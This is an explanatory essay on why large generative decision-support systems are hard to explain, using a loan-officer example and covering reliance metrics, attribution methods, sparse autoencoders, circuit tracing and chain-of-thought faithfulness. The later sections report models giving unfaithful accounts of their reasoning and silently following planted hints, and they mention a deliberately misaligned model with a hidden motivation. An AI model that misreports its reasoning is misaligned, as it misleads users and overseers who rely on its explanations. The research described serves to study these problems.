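# Why generative decision-support systems are hard to explain, and how that affects people's reliance on them

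## What is opacity in a decision-support system, and what would it mean to rely on one well?

A generative decision-support system is a large generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that advises a person who makes the final decision. The system is opaque when that person cannot tell how or why it reached its output. Suppose a loan officer pastes a small bakery's accounts into the system and asks whether the bank should lend. The system returns four fluent paragraphs that recommend refusal, citing thin margins and a large debt due in spring. The recommendation may be right, but it may also rest on a misread figure, or on nothing in the accounts at all. The officer has to accept or reject it, though the prose would look much the same in each case.

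The system in this example is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which word or part of a word is likely to come next. It writes an answer by repeating that prediction, adding one piece at a time to the text so far. Before release, developers train it further so that its continuations read as helpful answers.

An older decision aid would have given the officer a credit score, a single number on a known scale that was always the same for the same inputs. The bank could then count how many borrowers at each score had defaulted. A language model's advice is harder to check because it is open-ended, and one paragraph can be right while the next is wrong. In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu point out that the same input can also lead to different outputs, which confuses users and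 complicates checking. They describe one experiment in which accuracy fell when the prompt contained expressions of high certainty.

Much of the discussion of opacity starts from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016). Burrell wrote about systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, and distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state deliberately hides how its system works. The second is technical illiteracy, where a person has access to the code but can't read it. The third is the nature of learned models and the scale at which they operate.

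The vendor of the loan system could remove secrecy by publishing its training data, its standing instructions and every number inside the model. Teaching can remove technical illiteracy, at least for people with time to learn, which a loan officer with a full caseload probably does not have. Neither remedy removes the opacity of the learned model itself, because its behaviour depends on billions of unlabelled numbers that no programmer wrote. Even the developers, who have full access and extensive training, cannot fully explain individual outputs. A remedy for one source of opacity also does not necessarily help the person who decides. Publishing the model's numbers would give researchers material to study but would not help the loan officer.

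People often confuse interpretability with explanation. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person examining it can follow how its inputs lead to its outputs. An explanation is any supporting account that appears with an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. The bakery recommendation came with an explanation (thin margins, debt in spring), but that did not make the model more interpretable. Such an account can still be useful. Passi and colleagues distinguish explanations that help a user understand why a system produced an output from those that help the user check it, and they borrow an example about mazes. If a system answers only "yes" when asked whether a path runs through a maze, the user has to solve the maze to verify the answer. If the system also draws the path, the user can check it at a glance, even if the model did not find its answer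 by tracing that path.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does with advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) follow research on automation in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, but they can observe reliance by checking whether the person's final decision follows the recommendation.

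Trust and reliance do not always go together. Schemmer and colleagues give the case of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is best. A customer can also trust the adviser in general but conclude that a particular piece of advice is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also shape what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and warn that people can report high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. An experiment that reports only a change in trust therefore does not show whether people made better decisions.

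Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Suppose the system advises a loan officer to refuse a bakery's loan application. If the bakery is a sound borrower and the officer refuses the loan, the officer has overrelied. If the bakery is about to fail and the officer grants the loan, the officer has underrelied.

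*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines error recovery as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person rejects the system's answer and selects the correct one. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting the wrong answer means selecting the right one, but with more options a person can reject the wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), some participants saw the model's two leading candidate answers to questions on which its confidence was low. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time.

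Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice too much weight and to neglect evidence against it. It is one cause of overreliance, but people can also follow wrong advice after checking it carefully, because the error is hard to see. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to discard sound advice because a machine produced it.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it marks a hundred answers "90% sure", about ninety of them should be right. A well-calibrated system can still be a poor adviser, for instance if it is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence. Experiments are harder to interpret when calibration and accuracy vary together. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, the calibrated assistant was right on 71% of problems and the overconfident one on 64%. Some researchers, including Cohen and colleagues, use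 "calibrated reliance" to mean something close to appropriate reliance.

### A hundred cases

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications, each a yes or a no, and the system's advice is right in 80 of them. The officer follows 90% of the right advice, making 72 right decisions and overriding the other 8 recommendations. The officer also follows 70% of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 14, and overrides 6. Those 6 decisions are right because there are only two possible answers. The officer therefore makes 78 right decisions, while the system alone would have made 80.

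Two equations that Schoeffer and colleagues set out, one for the system's accuracy and one for the final accuracy, lead to a simple rule:

right decisions = right advice − right advice overridden + wrong advice overridden

Here that is 80 − 8 + 6 = 78. A person improves on the system only when good overrides outnumber bad ones.

| Behaviour | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Right decisions |
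|---|---|---|---|
| The officer in the example | 72 (90%) | 14 (70%) | 78 |
| More suspicious of all advice | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 72 |
| More willing to follow all advice | 76 (95%) | 17 (85%) | 79 |
| Follows everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 80 |
| Catches more errors | 72 (90%) | 10 (50%) | 82 |
| Rejects less right advice | 76 (95%) | 14 (70%) | 82 |

Overriding more recommendations indiscriminately lowers the number of correct decisions, because the system gives four right recommendations for every wrong one. Following every recommendation raises the number to 80. To pass 80, the officer has to get better at telling right advice from wrong. An officer who still follows 90% of the right advice has to override at least 9 of the 20 wrong recommendations, up from 6 now. An officer who still overrides only 6 wrong recommendations can override at most 5 right ones.

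The officer's 78 right decisions are more than guessing would produce. Someone who also followed 86 of the 100 recommendations, but picked them at random, would average about 72. So a person can be able to spot bad advice and still make fewer right decisions than the system would alone. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that, with a system this accurate, anyone who follows fewer than 60 of the 100 recommendations must do worse than the system, however well they choose which ones to reject.

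People in real experiments can fall further short of the system's accuracy than this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Participants had advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, and the researchers picked listings so that the advice was right in 75% of them. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They were right in 61.8% to 66.9% of trials, depending on how much of the system's assessment the screen showed, but would have been right in 75% if they had followed every recommendation. More than half of their mistakes came from rejecting right advice, so checking only for overreliance would have missed them.

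The difference between the lowest and highest scores in that experiment also shows how accuracy can mislead. With the barest display, people followed 67.8% of right advice and overrode 43.8% of wrong advice. With the fullest display, they followed 77.4% of right advice and overrode 35.4% of wrong advice. They had not become better at spotting errors, but their scores rose because they followed more advice of both kinds, much as in the table's third row, and most of the advice was right.

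Michelle Vaccaro, Thomas Malone and a colleague pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, and MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that combining them helped when people outperformed the AI and hurt when the AI outperformed people. This makes sense, since a person who is weaker than the system at a task will probably struggle to spot its mistakes.

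This count leaves out what the officer would have decided without any advice. Some of the 72 "followed" recommendations may have matched the officer's own view. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide first, see the advice and then decide again, and they count only the cases where the first decision and the advice differed. Most researchers now do something similar; Raees and Papangelis found a multi-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first guess, and that many decisions outside the laboratory have no unaided first step. For these reasons, overreliance figures from different experiments are not always comparable, even when they have the same name.

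Researchers also disagree about whether to judge reliance by how each case turns out. Passi and colleagues quote an example in which a person is historically right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it is wrong, a case-by-case count records overreliance, though most people would say the person acted sensibly. The alternative is to judge the strategy by whether the system was likely to do better than the person on this kind of task. By that standard, if the loan officer is right in only 60 cases out of 100 when working alone and cannot get any better at spotting errors, the officer should follow every recommendation. The advantage of the case-by-case standard is that a researcher with an answer key can apply it directly, and most of the experimental evidence is based on it.

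That evidence also comes mostly from studies of simpler advice than the officer received. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that the experiments on AI advice that multiplied around 2020 typically used models that predict a single label. In the few experiments they found on language models, people judged whether statements were true or false. The officer received four paragraphs about a bakery, some of them right, and advice of that kind does not fit neatly into either design.

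### The claim about opacity

Opacity might push people towards relying on a generative system too much or too little. A common claim is that it leads users to underestimate a model's limitations. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar effect, an "illusion of universal competence" that masks a model's weaknesses in particular domains, but they attribute it to the breadth of what the models can do rather than to opacity. They also list lack of interpretability among the reasons people distrust machines and reject good advice.

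Direct evidence for this claim about people's beliefs would show that users underestimate a system's error rate, and that their estimates get worse the less they can see of how it works. Showing that they follow wrong advice is not enough. The loan officer might know that 20 of the 100 recommendations are wrong and still follow 14 of those 20, because the officer can't tell which ones they are. Users may normally be in this position. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) observes that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard for them to notice, and that they may not learn the truth until later. A loan can take years to go bad, and if the officer refuses the bakery a loan, the bank may never learn whether the advice was right.

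## Why is a large generative model so hard to explain to a non-specialist?

A points-based credit score can be explained by showing how it was calculated. Suppose a bank gives a business 40 points for ten years of trading, 25 for healthy margins and 20 for low debt, and lends to any business with at least 60. A bakery with a long history, thin margins and heavy debt scores 40. The officer can tell the owner that the business fell 20 points short, and that either healthy margins or low debt would have made up the difference. No other factors entered the calculation. Following a single answer through a large language model shows that the model contains no such list of factors.

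### From prompt to answer

The software first cuts the officer's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so the vector for "spring" can take in information about the debt mentioned earlier in the line. Another step processes each position separately with a large set of neurons, simple units that each produce one number. Both steps add their results to the vectors, and by the last layer the vector at the end of the prompt reflects much of what came before it.

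From that final vector the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = e^z(i) ÷ (sum of e^z(j) over all tokens j)

Suppose the answer so far reads "I recommend", and only three continuations have any real chance: "refusing", "approving" and "requesting", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The software converts these scores into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. It picks one continuation at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next token. A four-paragraph answer takes several hundred rounds.

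The officer would therefore read "I recommend approving" about one time in four. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) separates the model, which only supplies probabilities, from the surrounding system, which uses them to produce text. An account of the model can explain why "refusing" had a 67% probability. If the system randomly selects "approving" instead, only chance explains why this officer got different advice from the next one. Developers can make the system always choose the most likely token, but the 67% probability would still need to be explained.

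On the scorecard, the weight on low debt is a single number with a name. A language model has billions of numbers, called parameters, and none of them is the weight on debt. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to them so that the correct next word becomes slightly more likely. The model uses largely the same parameters to process the bakery's debt as it does to process recipes and football results. Researchers can read every parameter and record the activity of every component, but the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

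Switching off one part of a model and watching what changes can give a misleading picture of what that part does. Quanta Magazine describes models with several independent groups of components that do the same job. In other cases, when researchers switched off a part, the remaining components took over its work.

### Scoring the words in the prompt

Someone who can't interpret the parameters can still edit the prompt and see how the output changes. Feature attribution does this systematically and scores each part of the input for its contribution. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes several ways of computing the scores. The simplest is to delete, mask or replace one token at a time and measure the effect on the output.

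A method called LIME makes many copies of the prompt, each with different words removed, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only around this one prompt.

SHAP, another widely used method, borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. SHAP treats the parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For n parts, the score of part i is:

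φ(i) = sum over every subset S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

|S| is the number of parts in the subset, and v(S) is the model's output given only those parts. The second bracket is the change in output when part i joins the subset. The first bracket weights that change so that the total is an average over every order in which the parts could be added.

Suppose the model sees up to three facts about the bakery, and v is the percentage of runs in which it recommends refusal. With no facts, v is 20. It rises to 30 with thin margins alone and to 40 with the spring debt alone, and falls to 10 with a long trading history alone. It is 80 with margins and debt, 20 with margins and history, 30 with debt and history, and 70 with all three.

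| Order in which the facts arrive | Thin margins | Spring debt | Long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| margins, debt, history | +10 | +50 | −10 |
| margins, history, debt | +10 | +50 | −10 |
| debt, margins, history | +40 | +20 | −10 |
| debt, history, margins | +40 | +20 | −10 |
| history, margins, debt | +10 | +50 | −10 |
| history, debt, margins | +40 | +20 | −10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | +25 | +35 | −10 |

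The three averages add up to 50, which is the rise from 20 to 70. Thin margins add 10 points when the debt is absent and 40 when it is present, because in this example the model reacts to the combination. Their average is 25, but they don't add 25 points in any row, so the averages can't be read as fixed points on a scorecard. If the officer left the margins out of the full prompt, the chance of refusal would fall by 40 points.

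Sun makes the same point with a fact-checking case in which the most important words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Separate scores for those words can't show that the prediction depended on "Rodney" appearing in both the claim and the evidence. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs.

The number of subsets grows much faster. Three facts have 8 subsets, and 20 facts have just over a million. Accounts that are a thousand tokens long have 2^1000, a number with 302 digits. Software therefore tries a small sample of subsets and estimates the rest. An analyst could divide the accounts into ten sections, which leaves only 1,024 subsets, but then the score for "liabilities" covers everything in that section.

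Even exact scores would not give the officer a reason. If the software highlights "debt", the model may have responded to the size of the debt or to its due date, or it may have misread £40,000 as £400,000. The highlight looks the same in all three cases. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the insides of a model, cites evidence that users systematically misread such highlights by treating highlighted regions as causes when the model did not rely on them.

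Some highlights don't reflect the model's computation. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced whole layers of image models with random values and the highlighted regions barely changed. Highlighting the words that received the most attention inside the model is also unreliable, because very different patterns of attention can produce identical outputs, as Jain and Wallace showed (summarised in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

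Attribution explains a single output, such as a credit score, but the bakery answer consists of perhaps 400 tokens, each with its own probabilities. The officer might ask about the word "refusing". But if the sentence began "Given the thin margins, I recommend", those words had already made refusal more likely, and everything after "refusing" depended partly on that word. Multiplying the 400 probabilities gives only the probability of this exact wording, and a differently worded answer could have given the same advice. Sun notes that researchers have adapted token scores to long outputs. Scoring each of 1,000 prompt tokens separately for each of 400 answer tokens would produce 400,000 scores.

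Counting how often the model recommended refusal avoided this problem in the three-fact example. But counting requires many runs for every subset, and it explains only the recommendation, not the four paragraphs of supporting argument.

### Features instead of neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model from its internal computations. It had early successes with image models, according to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Researchers found a neuron that responded to cars and drew on other neurons that responded to wheels below the car. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, they found a few neurons of this kind, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a neuron that is active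 for the colour blue, academic citations and the word "the".

The likely reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each neuron active alone stands for one concept and both active together stand for a third. The pattern is ambiguous when the first two concepts occur at once, because both neurons are then active, just as they are for the third. If that is rare, the benefit of representing an extra concept outweighs the occasional error. But anyone who inspects a single neuron sees a mixture of concepts.

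A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes a vector of activations x, the numbers that the neurons produce at some point in the model. It rewrites them as a much longer list of features f, then rebuilds the original from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the W and b terms are numbers that training adjusts. In the standard version, training minimises the sum of two terms:

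loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the features in f)

The first term, reconstruction, is small when the rebuilt vector x̂ is close to x. The second, sparsity, is small when nearly all the features are zero. A large λ produces a short list of active features and a poor copy of the original, while a small λ produces a better copy from a list too long to read.

Researchers, or another AI model, then read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a label. Amodei mentions one feature for hedging or hesitating and another for genres of music that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion concepts or more.

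A label is an interpretation and may be wrong. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a blog post by agarriga, reports a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues in which automatic labelling seemed to work as well on models with random parameters as on trained ones. The blogger blames the labelling for this more than the autoencoders.

The list of features isn't unique either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and showed that the smaller one's list was incomplete. They also showed that the features could be broken into smaller units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes from this work that the features, taken as mechanisms, are underdetermined. Two researchers using different autoencoders could therefore give the loan officer different lists of concepts for the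 same answer, and the model's activity might not show which list was right.

### Tracing a single token

Features show which concepts are active but not how they lead to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then one of Anthropic's production models.

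The researchers first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to stand in for the model's neurons. It learns to reproduce the neurons' output from a small number of active features. Training penalizes both poor reconstruction and the use of too many features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. The researchers then run one prompt through this replacement model. Wherever its results differ from the original's, they add an "error node", a correction with no interpretation. They copy the attention patterns from the original and hold them fixed.

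Next they compute how strongly each feature influences every later one by multiplying the feature's activity by the weight of its connection to the later feature. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features and links that runs from the prompt to one output token. Even a short prompt can have millions of links, so the researchers discard the weakest parts of the graph. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain. People then group related features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

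In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested this result on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the original model used the intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so even this answer had more than one cause.

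Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that the cases they published were successes and that even these captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. The loan officer's prompt would be far longer, and each graph covers one token of the answer. At three hours a graph, a 400-token answer would take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks, if every graph gave insight.

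In a separate test, Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the replacement model matches the original when it runs without corrections. The best replacement for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in half the cases. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest ones.

The graph also holds attention fixed, so it shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. The officer might well want to know why the answer emphasized the spring debt and left out a full order book, and the reason could depend largely on attention.

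Other groups have since reproduced many of the findings on small models. In a joint review that opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations report that error nodes often block the path they are trying to trace. They also point out that a graph records one run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. A graph of the bakery answer would also leave open how the model treats small businesses in general.

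### What later work has added

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of this work by replacing manual grouping with fixed rules that merge features according to how they respond to a set of test prompts. This saves experts time, but the output is still a graph.

Anthropic took a different approach in May 2026, translating activations directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The closer the rebuilt activation was to the original, the better the score. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, while guessing the average every time would capture 0%.

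The researchers reused a rhyme from the 2025 paper, in which a line ending in "grab it" leads to one ending in "rabbit". The descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to use "rabbit" before it began the second line. When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and fed the difference back into the model, the ending changed about half the time.

The text is much easier to read than a graph. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), only trained researchers can interpret the output of the earlier tools. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the text descriptions contained false statements about the prompt at a substantial rate, including quotations that did not appear in it. General themes were more reliable than details, and a statement that recurred across neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers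 therefore read for themes and check important findings by other methods.

A loan officer could catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but would find it much harder to catch a false description of the model's internal reasoning. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 200 tokens per activation, describing a 1,000-token prompt at a single layer would take about 150,000 words.

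### Is there a compact explanation to find?

Researchers disagree about how far work on explaining these models can go. Amodei argues that it is urgent because AI systems are "grown more than they are built", so nobody can say precisely why they make particular choices. He predicts a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years and says Anthropic aims to be able to detect most model problems by 2027. He also mentions mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions and the models' opacity prevents their use.

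However, a scan for problems could reliably detect a tendency to deceive without showing why a particular mortgage applicant was refused. Progress towards the 2027 goal might therefore do little to help the bakery's owner.

A month before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had become more doubtful about sparse autoencoders, one of the main interpretability tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether the autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations with labelled examples. The test concerned detection, and a probe that flags a harmful prompt does not explain how the model processed it. Partly because of the autoencoders' poor results, the team gave fundamental research on them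 lower priority "for the moment". It continued to study the insides of models, and in December 2025 *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a move away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems on which researchers can measure progress.

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to trying to explain a model through its parts, because a complex system has so many weakly connected parts that describing each one does not explain the whole. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracking molecules. An advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They recommend studying broad patterns of activity across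 many neurons instead.

The comparison between terabytes and a paragraph is a stronger argument against explaining a whole model than against explaining one answer. Most of what the parameters encode has nothing to do with the bakery, so a single recommendation could still have a short explanation. But the tracing results make that less likely. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that even in relatively simple contexts, only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could apparently describe the mechanisms faithfully. The point about unusual cases also applies to individual borrowers. A summary of how the model treats small businesses could be right about most bakeries and wrong about one that borrows every winter and repays every spring.

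Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months identifying a group of components for one task, and the components performed worse when the question's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the field's returns so far "roughly nonexistent". That judgment was already harsh in May 2025, given the Dallas experiment, and later work counts against it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian and other languages. The natural-language descriptions helped researchers trace this to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a test with a deliberately misaligned model, automated investigators found its hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool, compared with less than 3% without it. These gains are for developers, who have time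 to check leads and can discard bad ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite position, though not in direct answer to that essay. A network that succeeds on new cases must have learned some of the regularities in its training data, because memorisation alone would fail on those cases, and regularities can be captured in a shorter description. They conclude that the network's internal steps already form an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. Researchers can judge the extracted explanation by whether it matches the model's intermediate steps as well as its final output.

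This shows that researchers have something definite to look for, but not that a person could understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network might rely on "alien concepts", which matter to its behaviour but cannot be translated into human terms. They call the hope that such concepts are few or unimportant the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and present it as a conjecture without arguing that it is true. Hendrycks and Hiscott likewise say it is an assumption that AI reasoning runs on processes a person could grasp. The two sides therefore agree that this is unproven and differ mainly on whether it is a reasonable assumption to work from.

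### From the graph to the loan officer

Even if the optimists are right, someone has to shorten the explanation. The one-sentence version of the Dallas result is that the model links Dallas to Texas and then Texas to its capital. The experiments support that summary, but it omits the direct link from Dallas to Austin, the fixed attention patterns, the error nodes and everything the researchers discarded to make the graph readable. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

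These omissions do little harm when the reader already knows that the capital of Texas is Austin, but the loan officer has no known answer to check against. "The debt due in spring weighed against the loan" might be true and still leave out a misread figure that weighed more. A list of every cause would include that figure, but the officer couldn't read it. Sun describes the same conflict as one between faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reflects the computation behind the output, and plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable it seems to people. Cutting a graph down to a sentence makes it easier to understand but less complete, and the reader can't tell from the sentence what is missing.

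There is also no neutral way to choose what to keep. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what the person wants to do with it. The bakery's owner may want to know what to change before applying again, while the officer needs to know whether the system read the accounts correctly. A summary that serves one may be useless to the other, and the officer might be better off with a pointer to the relevant line in the accounts. A model can also write its own explanation of its reasoning, but that explanation may not be faithful.

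Little research examines how non-specialists handle mechanistic explanations. *PatchLens* notes that the existing tools assume technical expertise, and that the closest thing to a public version was an interactive article with a fixed set of examples, where readers could not try their own prompts. Nearly all the evidence on users comes from other methods, mainly ones that score parts of the input, and mostly from systems other than language models, and the results are mixed. According to *PatchLens*, that literature had not addressed whether non-experts can engage productively with mechanistic explanations, so it gives little basis for predicting whether an attribution graph would help a loan officer catch more wrong recommendations.

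## Can a model's own account of its reasoning be believed?

Attribution graphs take trained researchers hours to read, but the loan officer can get a readable explanation in seconds by asking the model why it recommended refusal. The reply might be that the debt due in spring is too large for the bakery's margins. The model generates this reply one token at a time, as it did the recommendation, and nothing in that procedure guarantees that the reply describes how the model computed the recommendation.

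An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what determined the model's recommendation. Suppose a model advises a loan officer to refuse a bakery a loan because it misread a £40,000 debt as £400,000. A faithful explanation would mention the £400,000, and the officer would probably spot the mistake. An explanation that cited only the bakery's thin margins would be unfaithful, but it could be just as convincing. The officer might check the margins, find that they really are thin, and refuse the loan without noticing the misread debt.

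### Traces, summaries and justifications

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer. The model then predicts its answer from text that includes the trace, so the trace can affect the answer, though it may not. A justification comes after the answer, as in the officer's case, so it can't have caused the answer. It can still be faithful if it correctly reports what caused the answer.

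Users often see only a summary of the trace. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why developers hold back the full text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A summary can mislead even when the trace is faithful, because it may omit the sentence that mattered. The experiments described below tested written-out reasoning and justifications, so a good result for a trace may not hold for its summary.

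### How Claude added 36 and 59

Faithfulness is hard to check because researchers rarely know what really determined an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a case where they partly knew, because they had traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method schools teach, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

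Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. The explanation describes a correct method of addition and leads to the right answer, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude's written steps matched its computation. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. But when Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it described a calculation that the researchers found no sign of. If the prompt also contained a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted number. The cosine result is weaker evidence than the addition result because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and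 could have missed the calculation.

### Planting a hint

Nobody has traced the computation behind most answers, so researchers often test a model's account of its reasoning by introducing a known influence. They ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

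*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues changed models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention those cues. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested models that write reasoning traces, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length does not show that it is complete.

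Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Across all the models, it was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 35.5% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

These rates describe the trace, which many users never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) compared traces with the answers that followed them, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

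| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answer would have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed hints 819 times and never mentioned them in its answers. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "source", a method that can miss paraphrases and count words used for other reasons.

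A hint can also come from outside the user's message. A bank's system might retrieve old emails in which the officer complains about restaurants and bakeries. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, for example in politics or ethics. Some prompts stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from material such as emails or browsing history. The information appeared either in the user's message or in text returned by a software tool.

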